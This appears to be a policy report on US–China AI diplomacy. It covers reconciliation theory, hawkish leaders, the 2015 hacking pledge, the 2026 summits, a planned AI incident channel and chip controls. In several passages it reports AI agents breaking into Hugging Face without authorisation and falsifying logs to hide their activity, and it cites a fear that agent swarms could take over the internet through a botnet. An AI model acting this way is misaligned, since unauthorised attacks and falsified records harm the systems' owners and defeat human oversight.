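*How Enemies Become Friends* (Kupchan, 2010) is the best-known comparison of such cases. Kupchan thinks peace begins when one state makes a concession because it can't keep competing. If the other state responds with restraint, their societies build ties, and people eventually come to describe the old enemy as a friend. He examines five attempts at reconciliation between pairs of states. Three succeeded, including the one between Argentina and Brazil. The attempts between Britain and Japan and between China and the Soviet Union failed.

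Three out of five is not a base rate either, and Kupchan says such lasting peace is uncommon. In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4*, a set of reviews of his book, Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues (2012) question how he chose his cases. One reviewer, Stacie Goddard, complains that "strategic necessity" seems to cover anything that makes a state want peace, so the theory is hard to prove wrong. She also finds little guidance in it for the United States and China. Kupchan says only that the two countries are unlikely to reconcile as easily or as fully as Britain and the United States did a century ago.

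Larger counts avoid some of this problem. Diehl and Goertz's *War and Peace in International Rivalry* identifies 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and classes only 63 as enduring. About 95% never became entrenched, but this is less encouraging than it sounds because many of those involved just one or two disputes. The United States and China, which fought each other in Korea and have quarrelled over Taiwan since, belong with the 63. Other researchers count from 34 to 290 rivalries, depending on the definition. A rivalry can also end because one side collapses, so even a perfect list of endings would not show how often friendly offers work.

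The long-term trend is more hopeful. Diehl, Goertz and Gallegos (2021) found in *Peace data* that rivalries became less common between 1900 and 2015, while more states came to live in security communities, whose members no longer expect to fight each other. *Making Up Is Hard To Do* (2023) proposes that former enemies reconcile faster if both are democracies and they trade a lot. Kupchan thinks neither condition is necessary. The United States and China trade a lot but are not both democracies, so their odds of reconciling differ somewhat between the two theories.

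All of these studies use a stricter standard than an AI agreement has to meet. The superpowers kept to the test ban through the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan while remaining rivals. Nobody seems to have counted how often hostile governments keep one limited promise, but they must do so more often than they make peace.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Kennedy could stop American nuclear tests on his own authority because his government owned every bomb and test site. Private companies own the most capable American AI models, so a president who promised China a slowdown might need a new law to enforce it, and the companies could fight that law in court. China's leaders have more power over their country's AI developers, though most of those are also private companies.

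Private ownership has the advantage of making violations harder to hide. The Soviet state hid Biopreparat for more than 15 years, partly because its scientists could not quit and talk to a newspaper, the way employees of American AI companies can and do. China would probably hear of a large American violation sooner than the United States would hear of a Chinese one, which makes an agreement safer for China and harder to win support for in Washington.

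Nuclear negotiators could also rely on the technology staying the same. An explosion in the atmosphere is the same now as it was in 1963, so the test ban has needed no revision. The freeze in North Korea failed partly because it effectively covered only one of the two routes to a bomb. Developers find new ways to improve AI models every year, and negotiators would have to keep adding them to the agreement. The North Korean freeze lasted eight years, long enough to cover the whole period from OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, to the present.

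The speed of AI development also changes what each side risks by pausing. When the United States left the Iran deal, Iran took its centrifuges out of storage and carried on. A Chinese developer that paused for a year under an agreement could restart its chips just as easily, but it could not recover the year. If American companies had kept going, China would be closer to Libya's position than to Iran's. Short pauses that both sides begin on the same day would limit that loss.

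The governments of 1963 also agreed on what they were afraid of. Scientists could measure fallout in milk and in children's teeth, and no official in either capital thought it benefited anyone. American and Chinese officials don't agree in this way on what AI might do, as Chen Yixin's worry about ideology showed. A shared fear is not enough, as the biological weapons case shows, since everyone understood the danger of anthrax. But without one, negotiators would struggle even to decide what to ban. Attacks by runaway AI agents, like the one on Hugging Face, are probably the closest equivalent to fallout, because both governments can see the damage and neither gains from it.

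Atmospheric nuclear tests earned nobody any money. Governments gave them up but kept their weapons, and the public hardly noticed. Limits on frontier AI, by contrast, would take away products that people use and profits that investors expect, so each government would face pressure to leave an agreement even if its rival had kept every promise.

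## Does a hawkish record help or hinder a leader who turns to cooperation?

A president who offers China a deal on AI has to persuade Americans as well as the Chinese government. Many political scientists think this is easier for a hawk, a leader who usually favours confrontation, than for a dove, who usually favours compromise. Voters trust the hawk not to give too much away. But his record gives foreigners a reason to doubt him, and it may have encouraged people at home who will try to undo any deal he makes.

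### Nixon's trip to Beijing

Richard Nixon made his name by pursuing Alger Hiss, a State Department official whom he suspected of spying for the Soviet Union. In 1966 he warned that appeasing China over Vietnam would lead to a third world war. A year later he wrote that the Chinese should not live in "angry isolation", but he argued against rushing to recognise their government or offer it trade. In March 1969, two months into his presidency, he refused a State Department proposal to lift restrictions on travel to China. In July 1971 he announced on television that he would visit China, and in February 1972 he met Mao Zedong in Beijing.

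Mike Mansfield, who led the Democrats in the Senate, said in December 1971 that perhaps "only a Nixon" could have opened relations with China and got away with it. The historian Pete Millwood disputes this in the Wilson Center's *No, Not Only Nixon Could Go to China*. Mansfield had called for an end to China's isolation in 1968, and he won re-election two years later with more than 60% of the vote. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, invited Mansfield to Beijing in April 1971, before inviting Nixon, but Nixon made sure that his own trip came first. Crean (2017) also found that informed Americans, and then the wider public, had dropped their opposition to dealing with China, which made Nixon's trip politically profitable.

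Mansfield's invitation to China isn't conclusive, since a senator can visit without committing the United States to anything. But if the public had already accepted better relations with China, Nixon's reputation protected him only from attacks that few voters would have supported. Some conservatives did attack him, and most Americans took little notice. Nixon's trip is therefore rather weak evidence of the hawk's advantage, though it is the most famous example.

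### Why voters might trust a hawk

In *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, Cowen and Sutter (1998) distinguish disputes about values, which no facts can settle, from disputes about information, in which everyone would agree if they knew what the president knows. Voters can't tell which kind they are looking at. When a dove proposes a deal with a rival, they don't know whether the facts favour it or he just likes deals. A hawk dislikes such deals, so if he proposes one, he has probably learned something that changed his mind.

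Suppose a president has 100 chances to make a deal with a rival, and half of the deals would be good for the country. The table uses invented figures to show how many deals he proposes.

| President | Good deals he proposes | Bad deals he proposes | Chance that a proposed deal is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 56% |
| Hawk | 20 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 91% |
| Hawk with another motive | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 67% |

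Voters are right to trust the hawk's proposals more, though he passes up 30 good deals and the dove passes up only five. The last row shows how easily a hawk can lose much of his advantage. Trump talks about AI as a race, but he is also famous for wanting deals. An American who thinks Trump wants chip sales or a trade agreement has less reason to assume that an AI agreement he proposes is safe.

Hawks may also have an electoral motive to cooperate. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz, 2005) models two distrustful states that need two rounds to learn whether cooperation is possible. Schultz points out that a leader from a hawkish party who tries diplomacy moves towards the political centre, where he may find more votes. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) identifies conditions under which a governing party's prospects improve the more out of character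 its policy is. But hawks are not always the ones who change course. In Marginal Revolution's *Candidate selection in an “only Nixon can go to China” world* (2013), Cowen notes that it wasn't Chairman Mao who deregulated the Chinese economy.

Mattes and Weeks (2019) ran a series of survey experiments, reported in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, and found that hawks are better placed at home to begin a reconciliation. People seem to take an out-of-character offer as a sign that the policy is sound and that the leader is more moderate than they thought.

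### What doves pay for a treaty

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, and most senators know far less about missiles than the president does. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, used a mathematical model and four treaties to study how a dovish president can win that vote. In their model, senators fear that a dovish president would cut weapons even if the other side planned to cheat. He can reassure them by winning over a well-informed senator who is more hawkish than they are. That senator can demand something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover.

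| Agreement | President | Senate vote | What hawks got in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | 88–2 | Mostly weapons that Nixon wanted anyway |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Withdrawn | An offer of higher defence spending |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush | Nobody against | Almost nothing |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | 71–26 | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons |

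The two most recent treaties are the best comparison because their terms were similar. Obama's officials spoke or wrote to one Republican senator, Jon Kyl, at least 30 times, and he still refused to back the treaty. They then found another Republican to work with, Bob Corker. Carter came close to winning enough support through concessions in 1979, but after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, no concessions would have been enough. Kreps and colleagues conclude that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat whom Nixon beat in 1968, could also have gone to China but would have had to make more concessions to win support at home.

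The comparison is imperfect. Russia invaded Georgia between Bush's treaty and Obama's, and Republicans in 2010 had an obvious interest in denying Obama a success. As the researchers who built the model admit, that motive is hard to tell from real hawkishness. Republican presidents may also have had it easier because nearly all Democratic senators voted for their treaties. A Republican who made an AI agreement with China couldn't count on the same Democratic support, because many people in both parties distrust China.

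A president who did have to win hawks' support for an AI agreement might offer them more military AI or tighter chip rules. The Soviet and Russian governments apparently didn't object to the spending that Carter and Obama promised. Chinese leaders would find tighter chip rules harder to ignore, because they would directly restrict Chinese companies. Those leaders might easily mistake a concession to hawks for evidence that the president never meant to keep the agreement.

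### How the offer sounds abroad

Mattes and Weeks found that hawks who turn to cooperation have an advantage with their own public. In the spring of 2021 they surveyed 4,575 American adults to see how people react to a hawk from another country. Participants read about a standoff in the Arctic in 2027, in which a fictional Russian leader closes some of his military bases and says he wants common ground. Some read that he had a reputation for favouring military solutions, and others that he favoured diplomacy. Participants then said whether the United States should close some of its own bases.

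| Stronger side in the Arctic | Russian bases closed | Support for closing US bases | Extra support if the Russian was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | 1 of 9 | 18% | Under 3 points |
| Russia | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

When the Russian leader closed just one base, people were 31 points more likely to believe that he wanted peace if he was a dove than if he was a hawk. Bigger gestures did not clearly narrow this gap. The researchers had expected a hawk to gain more from a bigger gesture, since he had more doubt to overcome.

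A hawk's advantage at home becomes a disadvantage abroad, at least with ordinary Americans judging a Russian leader. This is because his record reassures his own voters, who worry that he might be naive, but adds to foreigners' worry that he might be setting a trap.

The evidence is more encouraging for a hawk who can take a large step. When Russia was the stronger side, closing seven bases instead of one raised American support by 26 points, far more than the leader's reputation did. The larger closure reversed the balance of power, so Americans could respond without remaining the weaker side. China has less computing power than the United States, and its leaders may care more about how an American offer changes that balance than about who makes it.

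Governments may also see hawks differently than the public does. Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that foreign leaders like dealing with hawks from democracies because hawks can get an agreement accepted at home. Mao told Nixon that he "preferred rightists" because they could do what the left only talked about. In the Arctic experiments, participants with more education and political interest, who resemble officials more closely, mostly reacted like everyone else. But they weren't considering whether the Russian leader could carry out an agreement, as a foreign ministry would. A Chinese official could think Trump less sincere than a dovish president and still prefer to negotiate with Trump.

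However, Clare's *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* finds that governments concede more to a dove who faces hawkish opponents, because they want to keep him in office. Chinese leaders would have the same reason to concede more to Trump only if they expected someone harsher to replace him.

### Who could stop an American turn

Most American voters don't seem to oppose all contact with China, despite years of warnings about it. National Security Action's *American Public Opinion on Trump's Approach to China* (2025), a July poll, found that 70% of voters worried more about rising tension that could lead to conflict than about America failing to stand up to China. Only 30% of Republicans, and fewer Democrats, put stopping China from becoming the dominant world power among their top five foreign policy goals. The organisation campaigns on foreign policy and opposes much of what Trump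 does, so its findings need some caution. But the Institute for Global Affairs' *Reckless Peacemaker?* (2025) found that 54% of Americans would let Chinese students attend American universities, while nearly a third would restrict them. These questions were about China in general, and people might be more wary of selling it advanced chips.

Voters may take little notice of an AI agreement. Just before the vote on New START, 83% of Americans polled said they had heard little or nothing about it. The more serious opposition would probably come from people who follow the subject closely. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck found that presidents gain by acting out of character, while members of Congress gain by acting in character. A Republican president could therefore benefit from making an agreement while Republican senators benefited from attacking it.

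In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. The final law left that provision out, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 chip to China. This suggests that a determined president can get past a hostile Congress, but also that many senators were ready to write chip limits into law, where a later president couldn't easily remove them.

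Agencies and companies have their own interests. Officials who have spent four years building export controls will keep finding gaps to close, perhaps during negotiations, as the Commerce Department did three days before the Shenzhen summit. Chip designers want Chinese customers, while frontier model developers may benefit when their Chinese competitors are short of chips.

Rivals for office also have reasons to sound tougher than the president. Friedman (2022), in *Issue Image Tradeoffs*, found that voters see candidates who would raise defence spending as stronger leaders, even though most don't want the increase. A challenger in 2028 could look strong by attacking an AI agreement, even if most voters didn't want it cancelled.

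### The next president

Trump has to leave office in January 2029, 26 months after he met Xi in Shenzhen. If Chinese leaders were 90% sure that he would keep an agreement, but only 60% sure that his successor would, they would put the chance of it lasting at 54%. Despite their trust in Trump, that is below the two-thirds they needed in the earlier example. This is the most common form of the type-shift problem, and the current president can't solve it with a speech.

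An approaching election can also spoil the bargaining. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) shows that a hawk's threat to walk away and renegotiate later is more believable than a dove's. This can lead the hawk to reject a deal that would benefit both countries, and in extreme cases to end up with a worse one than a dove would have signed.

Successors sometimes finish what a rival party started. Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and the Senate approved it under Nixon, a Republican. Nixon resigned in 1974 before establishing full diplomatic relations with China, and Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, established them in 1979. By then both parties saw China as a useful partner against the Soviet Union. An AI agreement would need a comparable benefit that a new president could see directly, such as warnings from Beijing that had already stopped an attack.

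### Xi's security chiefs and Xi's age

Xi has no election to worry about, and in Goldfien's theory this reverses the hawk's advantage. An autocrat doesn't need voters to believe him, so his chances of making peace depend on how much he wants an agreement, and doves want one more. The theory is based on two cases in which a democratic hawk made peace with an autocratic dove: Reagan with Gorbachev, and the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin with the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat. If Xi is a hawk, the theory implies that he is less likely to make peace than a dove would be, but it doesn't rule peace out. Mao, who had sent Chinese troops to fight Americans in Korea, was hardly a dove, and he received Nixon.

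The theory also explains why Xi's toughness may not help him with his own officials. Voters trust a hawk because he knows things they don't, but the head of an intelligence service has his own information. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has said publicly that American AI systems endanger China's infrastructure, and Xi's reputation won't persuade him that they don't. Xi could overrule or replace him, but an American president can't do that to a hostile Senate.

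Public opinion probably limits Xi less than it limits Trump, but more than outsiders often assume. The Chinese government encourages nationalism without fully controlling it. When researchers presented Chinese people with possible outcomes of the trade war, participants' approval of the government depended on whether it seemed resolute and on how the economy fared. An AI agreement that looked like submission to American chip rules could therefore be unpopular, but one that brought in more chips might not be.

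Xi has led the Communist Party since 2012, and China abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018. He can plausibly promise to keep an agreement well beyond 2029, which no American president can do. But he is 73 and has no obvious successor, so the agreement would depend heavily on his health. It would also depend on his continued support, since few people in China could stop him from abandoning it.

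### What a hawk is able to promise

A hawkish president has a better chance of getting an agreement with China through the Senate, so he should probably seek a treaty rather than an informal agreement. A treaty takes longer, and a later president can still withdraw from it, as Trump did from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. But a large vote in favour would show Chinese leaders that many senators from both parties supported it, including some who would still be in office after 2029.

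He can't rely on his sincerity as a guarantee, because his record has made it less believable abroad, and he can't speak for his successor. Steps that both governments can complete before January 2029, such as delivering chips or installing monitoring equipment, would therefore help, because a new president would have trouble reversing them.

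## What have US–China talks on AI delivered so far?

The talks have produced two statements about human control of weapons, a plan for a warning channel, and a dialogue. Nobody can yet check most of the two governments' promises. In 2015 they made a comparable promise, not to hack each other's companies for trade secrets, and enough time has passed to judge whether they kept it.

### The 2015 pledge against stealing trade secrets

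On 25 September 2015, at the White House, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. They also agreed on a hotline and regular meetings between ministers. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, so it would not have barred a theft like the one the US government had disclosed earlier that year. In that theft, hackers whom American officials linked to China took the records of about 21 million people from the federal personnel agency.

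The Chinese government had a good reason to sign whether or not it meant to comply. The Obama administration was preparing sanctions over the hacking, and Xi had sent his security chief to Washington two weeks earlier to discuss the problem. The signature was therefore weak evidence that the government's intentions had changed.

The pledge provided for no inspectors, so most of the public evidence came from private security companies. CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the first three weeks, starting the day after the announcement. But FireEye, which tracked 72 groups it believed were Chinese, reported in June 2016 that their successful break-ins had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline began more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye attributed it partly to Xi's reorganisation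 of the army and to earlier American pressure. The remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect.

In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with hacking dozens of companies for China's Ministry of State Security. China's foreign ministry replied that the United States had invented the facts, that China had never supported the theft of trade secrets, and that the Americans were the ones spying on everybody.

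The American account has more support, since Britain, Australia and other governments made the same accusation. But even on that account, American companies got a couple of quieter years. These may have ended because China had less to lose by then. The United States had already carried out a threat that once encouraged restraint, putting tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods, partly to punish China for taking technology.

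### Three meetings under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks about the risks of AI. Agreeing to talk meant giving up almost nothing, and a government that only wanted to find out what the other side knew would also have agreed.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In their accounts of the meeting, US officials emphasised that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials emphasised that they had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

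In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This time the two governments published almost identical wording. The United States had made the same commitment on its own in 2022 and had been urging China to match it, so only China's agreement was new.

Few leaders want a machine to decide whether to start a nuclear war, so even an insincere government would probably have agreed to leave that decision to humans. That makes the promise fairly easy to believe, but it also means it reveals little about what either government intends to do with AI elsewhere. Neither government can check the other's launch procedures, and the wording would still allow a system in which an officer has two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation.

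### The summits of 2026

Trade took up much of the Beijing summit in May 2026. Trump and Xi set up a Board of Trade to arrange tariff cuts, and China promised to buy aircraft from Boeing. The US and China held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term four months later.

The AI dialogue took place in the United States during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN. The delegates in Geneva had been diplomats and security officials. Putting trade negotiators in charge may help, since Bessent and He already meet often and can bargain over chips and minerals as well as safety. But it also makes the AI talks vulnerable to tariff disputes, and the current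 trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

The presidents then met in Washington. According to the White House, they agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and another exchange by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). CBS News reported that the White House also said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Chinese publications continued to call it artificial intelligence. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), for example, refers to the "China–US AI dialogue". The name itself hardly matters, but the difference may mean that the White House described a fuller agreement than the Chinese government thought it had made.

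The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and American officials had announced the incident channel before the presidents met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more seriously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included Bessent's rule that humans should take part in military decisions. The Chinese foreign ministry reported only that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the ministry did not mention limits on military systems.

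Bessent also described the rule in two ways in the same interview. AsiaOne reported that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Under the second version, a general could approve an attack and then let software choose the targets. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the rule would work in practice.

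Bessent's rule covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but there is less evidence that China agreed to it. Governments would also be more tempted to break it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide and act faster than an enemy. Requiring a human to approve each step would remove some of that advantage. An army that planned to keep the advantage could still accept the rule, because nobody has defined what the human must do.

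On the day he met Xi, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said its bad elements needed careful management. This position is compatible with a warning channel but would be hard to reconcile with a joint limit on what developers may build.

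Chinese leaders have not offered to slow down either, and Xi's proposals would spread AI faster. In July he said AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo performance. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large developing countries.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN. A week later, Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) covered the two countries' dispute over AI and chips but mentioned no result from that round.

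### What the incident channel still lacks

The White House said in September that the two countries had agreed to establish a channel. By November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported an agreement in principle to explore one, and said its scope and operation were still unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

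The two sides first have to decide what counts as an incident, and the experts VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Triolo, the critic of the chip controls, thought an autonomous agent getting into a website without permission would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shut down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold but might not have met Chan's.

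A low threshold for alerts would produce many of them, and each could reveal a weakness in the sender's models. If the threshold were high, the channel might go unused for years, and officials would then have to learn how to use it during an emergency.

Governments also can't report incidents they haven't heard about. Triolo said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. California has had such a rule since January 2026, but it usually gives developers 15 days to report, and a warning to Beijing would be useless by then. Even a willing company may find out late. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then.

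The channel also needs people to answer calls. Triolo thinks it would need its own technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier who spend most of their time on trade are not well placed to relay such news in the middle of the night.

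Even a fully staffed channel would have a credibility problem. Sisson divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, American officials would want to tell Beijing so, but they would say the same thing if they had ordered the attack. Beijing would have little reason to believe the message unless it came with something an attacker would hold back, such as a way to shut the agent down. Records of the agent's actions might help, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

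Joining the channel therefore reveals little about a government, because one that planned to cheat could join and report only what was already public. Reporting incidents that nobody else had noticed could reveal more. This can be illustrated with invented figures for the observer who thinks there is a 14% chance that the other government is sincere. If 95% of sincere governments and 80% of cheats would report an incident he already knew about, such a report would raise his estimate to only 16%. If 50% of sincere governments and 10% of cheats would report an incident that nobody else had noticed, one such report would raise his estimate to 45%.

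Hotlines can also fail when people most need them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo is more optimistic about an AI channel. He thinks it could remain useful in tense periods, though how long it lasted would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information.

### Chip rules before and after the talks

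A week before the Shenzhen summit, China Daily complained in an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), that the United States was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. The United States is doing both, as it did during the earlier talks.

| AI talks | What they produced | American action around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2023 | A plan to hold talks | Wider chip controls, four weeks earlier |
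| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of complaints | Withdrawal of some licences to supply Huawei, a week earlier |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons use | Limits on advanced memory chips, two weeks later |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a planned incident channel | Public accusations of distillation, about two weeks earlier |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, by the American account | Limits on renting chips abroad, three days earlier |

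If American officials act against Chinese AI around every meeting, whoever is president, the timing of the November 2026 rules is poor evidence that Trump was using these talks as a cover. The rules also had domestic causes. They followed allegations that smugglers were sending Nvidia chips to China, and the Republican Party's recent defeat in the midterm elections had strengthened calls for a harder line. But a Chinese official looking at the same table would conclude that talking to the Americans doesn't bring relief from the controls.

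The rules could seriously harm Chinese developers. According to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The effect will depend on enforcement, but the rules have reportedly already slowed work on some Chinese models.

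China responded cautiously. Its Commerce Ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. But a week later China extended its pause on export limits for gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in products from chips to military equipment. It could have retaliated by letting the pause run out. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that different American agencies had "different practices" and that China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted.

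Extending the pause is better evidence of good intentions than the statements about human control, because China kept supplying something it could have withheld, but it is still fairly weak. A Chinese government that planned to exploit the United States might also wait, since Trump had been lobbying Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of selling advanced chips to China. Xi also wants calm before a party congress next year, and the ministry can end the pause at any time.

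Zhou's remark suggests that at least some people in Beijing don't attribute every American restriction to one hostile plan. They have some reason not to, since Bessent has acknowledged disagreeing with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, although he later played down the disagreement. But if Chinese officials excuse a new restriction because it came from the Commerce Department, they should also hesitate to treat an offer from the Treasury as American policy.

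The chip controls may be losing their bargaining value. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips for its next flagship models, according to Anews. Relaxing the controls would be the strongest signal the United States could send, but it becomes a smaller concession as Chinese developers need American chips less. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. If he is right, Washington still has time to bargain with the controls.

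The Chinese government has also proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data. These could be a real safety measure, since they would keep dangerous tools from spreading, but they would also keep useful technology at home, which Beijing accuses Washington of doing. On 4 December the Chinese foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain" of export controls.

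### How much more could the talks deliver?

McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations allow, but he thought dialogue could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but she said even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wanted the two sides simply to begin discussing how each sees the dangers.

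These analysts mostly agree that the results so far are small, but they disagree about whether small results lead to bigger ones. The record since 2015 is not encouraging. The hacking pledge lost its effect within about three years, and the Geneva meeting was not followed by a second. The 2026 talks have at least continued through a new round of chip restrictions.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that success would depend on turning the presidents' agreements into working arrangements, so that presidents no longer had to step into every dispute. The incident channel does not meet that standard yet. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Sun wants to reduce this dependence on the two leaders, and Trump leaves office in January 2029.

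The talks will probably turn next to methods for testing models before release. Bessent has said that he expects the two sides to compare their methods, and Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposes also discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Trump's opposition to international regulation makes Abiri's proposal difficult, because it would mean agreeing on obligations. Even an insincere government would gladly compare methods, since it would learn how its rival tests models. But the meetings would also introduce the two countries' engineers, and Argentine and Brazilian experts had met for years before their presidents opened any nuclear plants to each other.

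Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have to decide what happens to the trade truce. If the truce lapsed in January but the AI dialogue continued, that would be better evidence of a shared interest in safety than another joint statement, because a government discussing AI mainly to protect its trade would have much less reason to keep talking.

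## Can AI companies that warned against China now win Chinese cooperation?

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan for slowing AI down won't fully work unless Chinese developers slow down too, and he has argued since 2024 that democracies must stay ahead of them. Other American developers have also warned against China, but Anthropic has explained its views at unusual length, so we can check how much of its position has changed.

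### What Anthropic said before September 2026

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually its adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete. So he was already offering rivals a kind of cooperation, but only once they had stopped competing.

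Three months later DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, and Amodei replied with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought chip controls could still keep China from catching up, and that a temporary American lead might become a lasting one because AI can help build better AI. He also wrote that he didn't see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies worldwide. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, said no other frontier developer had gone that far. The ban must have lost the company some sales, though it may also have made its models harder to copy. This hostile signal is probably the costliest Anthropic has sent about China, and the company's friendlier statements have required no comparable sacrifice.

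In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He also argued that if democracies kept chips from autocracies for a few years, they would gain a lead that they could use to build AI more carefully.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) called for an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company asked Washington to stop chip smuggling, cut off access to rented chips abroad, tighten sales of chipmaking equipment and punish distillation. It supported safety talks with Chinese experts, but thought they would go best while America had a large advantage. In its hopeful scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, and Chinese readers cannot learn from the paper when Anthropic would consider that lead big enough.

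### A slower pace with the same chip controls

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow AI down because it had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

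He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access of employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
2. Developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

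The third step has four levels, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and the highest is a full pause. A speed limit on AI that improves itself falls in between, which Amodei modeled on SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped missiles. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles but can't measure how fast AI improves itself.

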